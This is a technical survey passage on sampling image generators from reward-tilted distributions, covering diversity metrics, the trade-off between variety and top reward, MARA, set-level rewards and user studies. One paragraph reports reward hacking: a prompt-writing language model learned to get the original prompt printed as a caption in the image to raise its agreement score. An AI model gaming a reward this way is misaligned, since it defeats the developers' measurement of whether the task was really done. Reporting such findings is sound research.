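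Suppose one model draws two unrelated images equally often. Another draws one image 70 percent of the time and each of 30 other unrelated images 1 percent of the time. The two models' average pairwise distances are almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.51, but their Vendi scores are 2.0 and 5.1.

Recall instead measures coverage, the share of reference images that lie close to at least one generated image, where "close" depends on the spacing between the generated images. Recall largely ignores proportions, so a model that generates 99 red cars for every blue one can score as well as a model with the correct nine-to-one ratio.

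All three metrics miss any difference that the feature network doesn't capture, and different networks can give conflicting results, as LPIPS and DINO did for the Noise Hypernetwork. Pixel variance needs no network but counts a change in brightness as variety. A diversity metric that is rewarded during training no longer provides independent evidence, so Passaro and colleagues exclude comparisons that use a feature network related to the one in a method's reward.

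The choice of prompts can matter as much as the choice of network. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text, using RAM with a KL weight of 2, halved diversity on text-rendering prompts but reduced it by only 11 percent, from 0.274 to 0.245, on the general prompts of DrawBench.

### Evidence beyond toy problems

Semantic noising has had the most direct test on realistic images, in which its samples were compared with reweighted ImageNet samples. The two sets agreed on average score and realism, but this does not show that their distributions are equal. Diffusion Tree Sampling and outsourced diffusion sampling were tested by comparing the small CIFAR-10 images they generated with real images of the requested class, which also counts the base model's own errors as mismatch. The interacting-particle method passed a check on protein orientations, but this covers only one property of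 a high-dimensional target.

Experiments on full text-to-image models usually don't test whether samples match the target. Jain and colleagues compared the highest reward their search variant found. Passaro and colleagues generated 64 images per prompt and measured their Fréchet distance from 64 images from the base model. An exact tilt differs from the base, so its distance should not be zero, and a smaller distance can mean the model is further from the target. Small samples also inflate the distance. The covariance of 64 images has rank at most 63, while standard Inception features have 2,048 dimensions, so even two batches from an unchanged model would be some distance apart.

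Weighting the base images by exp(r/β) would turn this measurement into a test of the tilt, and for mild tilts it would take little computation. If ImageReward has a standard deviation of about 0.5 on Stable Diffusion 2.1, as estimated earlier, 130 base images per prompt give an effective sample size of 100 at β = 1. That is enough to estimate the diversity of an exact tilt and compare it with that of the published Feynman–Kac steering run at β = 1, where diversity fell by nearly half. At the method's main setting, β = 0.1, a few hundred base images would contain very few of the high-reward images that dominate the target.

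## Should the goal be the tilted distribution or the single best image?

A sampler could pass all of these tests and still be of little use if people do not want samples from the tilted distribution. The main alternative is to aim for the highest-reward image and give up variety. The better goal depends mostly on how many images a person looks at and how closely the reward matches their taste.

### Choosing from several images

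*T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) reports that image platforms typically show four to eight images per prompt so that users can pick one. Prompts leave many details open, and people want different things from them. For a prompt about people at a table with laptops and books, one participant asked for different laptops and viewpoints, another for different activities, and a third for different ethnicities.

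The three-image example shows how much variety helps a user who can choose among several images. Suppose one user agrees with the reward and rates images A, B and C at 0, 1 and 2. A dissenting user likes B best and rates them at 0, 2 and 1. Each user sees four independent draws and keeps their favorite. The table gives the average rating of the kept image and of a single draw.

| Generator | Agreeing user, one image | Agreeing user, best of four | Dissenting user, one image | Dissenting user, best of four |
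|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.44 |
| Tilt, β = 1 | 0.81 | 1.59 | 0.99 | 1.83 |
| Tilt, β = 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.95 | 1.22 | 1.82 |
| Tilt, β = 0.25 | 1.91 | 2.00 | 1.08 | 1.29 |
| Always image C | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A user gains nothing from receiving four copies of C instead of one. With four images per user, sampling from the tilted distribution at β = 0.5 instead of always returning C lowers the agreeing user's rating by 0.05 and raises the dissenting user's by 0.82. The tilted distribution therefore has the higher average rating once more than about 6 percent of users dissent. With one image per user, that threshold is 74 percent.

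A spread also limits the damage from errors in the reward. If the reward model misses a flaw in image C, four draws are all flawed 0.2 percent of the time at β = 1, compared with 69 percent at β = 0.25.

Maximizing a reward can produce images that people like less. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a prompt 20 ways, kept the version whose image scored highest, and repeated this up to five times. Participants then made 7,650 blind comparisons between pairs of images. The fitted preference scores imply that people chose the original image over one optimized for HPSv3 about 58 percent of the time, and over one optimized for the quality model Q-Align about 63 percent of the time. A mild tilt might have avoided this, but the study did not include one.

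Another argument for the tilted distribution is that β explicitly sets how much reward must justify each nat of KL divergence from the base model. Early stopping and best-of-n make a similar trade-off without making this rate explicit.

### When one image is enough

Someone who needs a picture for a slide may take the first acceptable result. Generating extra images also takes time and money. Khanuja and colleagues report that four images take 5 to 11 seconds on a high-end GPU with Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Qwen-Image.

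If each user sees one image, sampling from a distribution can't give a higher expected rating than always showing the image with the highest average rating, because the expected rating of a sample is an average of the images' ratings. In the example, that image is C if most users agree with the reward and B if most disagree.

For checkable prompts, a wrong image has no value to the user, so β should be as small as possible. If the base model succeeds half the time and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, an exact tilt at β = 1 still fails 27 percent of the time. Lowering β loses little variety, because as β approaches 0 the tilted distribution approaches the base distribution restricted to correct images. The two goals conflict mainly when the reward is graded, as human-preference scores are, because the limit is then usually a single image.

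### How small reward differences take over

GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) object to the tilted distribution itself. They find that, under common settings, even a perfect optimizer with unlimited compute would return a distribution concentrated on one mode, so a better algorithm cannot restore the variety.

One cause is weak regularization. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, if two outcomes have equal base probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

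A small difference in preference reward often means that people disagree. If 55 percent of voters choose image A over image B, a Bradley–Terry model gives A a reward 0.2 higher. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the odds of A over B by 55/45. At β = 0.01, it multiplies them by about 500 million, even though nearly half the voters preferred B.

The other cause is imbalance in the base model. Tilting preserves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded outcomes, as with the red and blue cars. Lowering β removes wrong answers but does not make a rare correct answer more common relative to equally rewarded ones.

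When both the rewards and the base probabilities differ, β decides which outcome wins. The two are equally likely at

β = (r(B) − r(A)) / (log p(A) − log p(B)).

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the common mode has a reward of 0.75 and a base log-probability of −4.05, and the rare mode has a reward of 1 and a base log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives β ≈ 0.132 as the temperature at which the two modes are equally likely. The common mode is still slightly more likely at β = 0.15, while at β = 0.01 the rare one is about ten billion times as likely. A single temperature can make two modes equally likely, but generally not three. In the three-image example, A and B are equally likely at β = 0.97, and B and C at β = 0.62.

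Reversing the KL penalty does not solve the problem. With KL(p, q) in place of KL(q, p), the optimum is

q(x) = β p(x) / (Λ − r(x)),

where Λ is the constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. This distribution also preserves the base's ratio between equally rewarded outcomes, and it also concentrates on the highest rewards as β shrinks.

### Equal weight for every good outcome

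GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward so that the optimum covers every good outcome. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold τ for what counts as good. Among the good samples in a training batch, it takes the one that is most probable under the base as the anchor z. Rewards below τ stay as they are. Every good sample x gets the new reward

r̄(x) = r(z) + β log(p(z)/p(x)).

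Substituting this into the tilt gives p(x) exp(r̄(x)/β) = p(z) exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for every good x, so the target is uniform over good outcomes. Bad outcomes keep the weight they had relative to the anchor.

In the three-image example with τ = 1 and β = 0.25, B is the anchor and C's reward falls from 2 to 1.40. The target gives B and C 49 percent each and A about 2 percent. The best of four draws averages 1.93 for both users. No ordinary tilt in the table does as well for the two users together.

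The experiments covered language and chemical models, not images. In the simplest one, a 3-billion-parameter language model had to answer 1 or 2, and both were correct. Across several penalty weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the base model already favored. Many MARA runs gave both numbers about equally often. A model that exactly matched the ordinary runs' target would have kept the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, the optimizer must have contributed to the collapse.

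On creative questions, GX-Chen and colleagues compared two versions of MARA with GRPO and RLOO, two standard reinforcement learning methods. On a reward model not used in training, the MARA versions scored 1.45 and 1.60, compared with 1.32 for GRPO and 1.28 for RLOO. They also gave slightly more distinct answers. But diversity in the meaning of the answers did not improve, and all the trained models scored below the base model on that measure. In drug design, MARA found about 4 percent more unique high-scoring molecules on each of two tasks at the lower of two score thresholds, with similar structural diversity overall.

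Applying MARA to image generators would be difficult. Its formula needs p(x), which a language model computes exactly but a diffusion model does not directly provide. Giving every good image equal density would not give every composition equal weight, since compositions with more possible variations would get more. MARA also cancels out the base model's probabilities for images above the threshold by giving less probable images a higher reward, and these would include implausible images that the reward model overrates. Liu and colleagues' cluster bonus in DiverseGRPO avoids computing densities, but it does not produce an equal-weight target either.

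### Setting β

Someone who accepts the tilted distribution as the goal still has to choose β, and reward scales are arbitrary. A Bradley–Terry reward on its original scale gives β some meaning. With β = 1/n, the tilt multiplies the odds of image A over image B by the odds that n independent voters would all choose A rather than all choose B. So β = 0.25 corresponds to four unanimous voters, and β = 0.001 to a thousand. This interpretation no longer applies if the reward model is rescaled after training or combined with other scores, as many are.

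The same β also shifts the distribution more for some prompts than for others. Suppose rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 on one prompt and 2 on another. At β = 1, the average reward rises by 0.25 on the first prompt and by 4 on the second, with KL divergences of 0.125 and 2 nats. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as Flow-GRPO does, would equalize the divergences. But if the images for a prompt are all about equally good, most of the variation in reward may be noise in the reward model, and training would then favor that noise as strongly as it favors real differences in quality on other prompts. TRAILMIX instead fixes the average reward, which requires knowing what score is good enough for each prompt.

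### A narrow base

Staying close to the base distribution is worth a lower reward only if that distribution is good. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (Bhat, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) observes that the widely used generator FLUX.1-dev gives nearly redundant images for the prompt "a portrait photo of a woman".

Khanuja and colleagues found evidence that newer generators can be even narrower. They scored sets of four images with a Vendi score that counts only differences in the attribute a user had asked to vary. Converted to an effective number of distinct images out of four, the score for independent samples was about 1.6 for two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and only 1.4 for Qwen-Image and the fast generator FLUX.2 [klein]. Even sampling exactly from a tilted version of such a base model would usually add little variety.

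### Rewards for a whole distribution

A reward can instead score the distribution of images directly. In *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models*, Howard and Nüsken maximize R(q) − β KL(q, p), where R assigns a number to the whole distribution q. (They absorb β into R.) The optimum satisfies

p*(x) ∝ p(x) exp(Ψ(x; p*)/β),

where Ψ is the rate at which R changes as q gives more probability to x. If R is concave, there is only one such distribution. If R is simply the average of r, then Ψ = r and the ordinary tilt returns.

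For example, suppose 90 percent of the base's cars are red, and R = −5(share of red cars − 0.5)². At β = 1, the optimum has 66 percent red cars. An ordinary tilt with a bonus of 1.55 for every blue car would give the same result, but the developer would have to know the right bonus in advance. With this R, the bonus follows from the base's imbalance and would be zero for a balanced base.

The sampler uses interacting particles. How each particle's weight changes depends on how the whole distribution is changing, which depends on all the weights, so the method solves for them together at every step. The particles converge to the target as their number grows. Howard and Nüsken tested this on simple mixtures and on proteins. For HIV-1 protease, the base model produced the closed shape 83 percent of the time, whereas laboratory measurements suggest 25 percent. As they increased the reward's weight,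 the distribution of generated structures moved toward the measured one.

There was no test on images, and Howard and Nüsken warn that resampling may return several versions of a similar image. Passaro and colleagues bring distribution-level rewards to the fine-tuning of image generators. (Replacing the KL penalty with a Wasserstein distance changes the target too, by moving images instead of rebalancing them.)

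### Choosing the set itself

A user sees only a handful of images from the distribution. In the three-image example, a set with one copy each of B and C gives both users a rating of 2.00, which independent draws cannot guarantee. *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation* (2025) builds such sets by generating many candidates and keeping a group that is varied and good. In Khanuja and colleagues' tests, this method started from 128 candidates and used 3.3 to 21.9 times the denoising compute of independent sampling.

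In T-DIG, Khanuja and colleagues' own system, the user states what should vary. A language model then turns the prompt and the request into several more specific prompts for a frozen generator. Reinforcement learning trains this language model with a reward for the whole set. Across four generators, variety in the requested attribute averaged 2.3 times that of independent samples, while agreement with the original prompt fell by less than 2 percent. CADS, which adds noise to the prompt's embedding, produced nearly as much overall variety, but much less of it was in the requested attribute.

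Set-level rewards can be hacked too. When Khanuja and colleagues rewarded variety alone, the prompt-agreement score fell from 0.87 to 0.23. After they added penalties for losing agreement and for long prompts, the language model learned to get the original prompt printed as a caption in the image, which raised the agreement score. They then had to add a penalty based on a human-preference model.

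### Targets for one person

The case for showing only the highest-scoring image would be stronger if the reward matched each user's taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu et al., 2026) fits a reward to each user's past choices. A shared network scores every image on 50 visual features, and a Bradley–Terry model estimates how much weight each user puts on each feature. On held-out choices by 631 Pick-a-Pic users, the personalized reward predicted the preferred image 77 percent of the time, versus 70 percent with the same weights for everyone.

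Bai and colleagues then used gradient ascent on the starting noise to find images that scored highly for each user. When shown examples of a user's past choices, GPT-5.5 picked these images over ordinary Stable Diffusion 3.5 images in 63 percent of comparisons. The users did not judge the images.

Real users judged the images in Maerten and colleagues' study, though only six users had images optimized for them. The researchers trained a personal reward model on about 50,000 ratings of AI-generated images and on existing ratings of artworks and photographs. On an Elo scale, images optimized for the viewer's own taste scored 1065, images optimized for someone else's taste scored 1038, and unoptimized images scored 1016. The personal images would therefore beat the unoptimized ones about 57 percent of the time. Nearly half of the 49-point gain did not depend on whose taste the images were optimized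 for.

Personal rewards are also uncertain. When two people ranked a pair of images in opposite orders, Maerten and colleagues' model predicted a person's choice correctly 61 percent of the time for people in its training data and 55 percent for new people, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When a person's taste is this uncertain, a varied set of images is still useful.

### What user studies have measured

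People seem to value variety when they can direct it. In Khanuja and colleagues' study, 58 participants made 405 usable requests with T-DIG, and 89 percent of their responses rated asking for variations as more useful than accepting independent samples. Other raters scored sets of four images for variety in the requested attribute and agreement with the prompt. They judged T-DIG's set more varied than the independent samples and at least as faithful in 57 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the generator. In *Varif.ai to Vary and Verify User-Driven Diversity in Scalable Image Generation* (2025), participants were more satisfied with the diversity they achieved using a dedicated tool than using prompts alone.

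More variety does not always improve the whole task. *Expandora* (2025) tested a tool that broadens the range of design ideas. Seven of eight participants preferred it for diverse exploration, but only five preferred it for creative exploration overall, and scores on a standard creativity-support questionnaire did not differ. Participants said that creative work also requires narrowing ideas, which the tool hardly supported.

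Most studies of image generators ask about variety and quality separately:

| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Diverse Text-to-Image Generation via Contrastive Noise Optimization* (2025) | 32 participants, 30 pairs, one question on quality and one on diversity | Preferred to CADS by 79% for quality and 84% for diversity |
| *It's Never Too Late* (2026) | Grids of four images for 80 prompts, 10 votes per pair, "which grid of images has higher variety?" | Highest win rate on all three generators |
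| Sorokin and colleagues | 20 participants, 4,800 votes, separate questions on diversity, prompt match and appeal | ImageReFL preferred to ReFL by 69–77% for diversity and 52–71% for prompt match |

*Scaling Group Inference* likewise ran one study on the diversity of sets and another on the quality of single images, and participants in the Annealed Importance Guidance study answered questions about both diversity and quality. The result is clearly good when a method wins on both, as contrastive noise optimization did, but when a method gains variety and loses quality, we can't tell from separate answers which set people would prefer.

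No one appears to have shown people either four varied images or four similar ones with higher rewards, and then asked how much they like the one they would keep. Repeating that comparison at several temperatures would show which β is best for a given group of users, but it would require a sampler that reaches the tilted distribution at each temperature.
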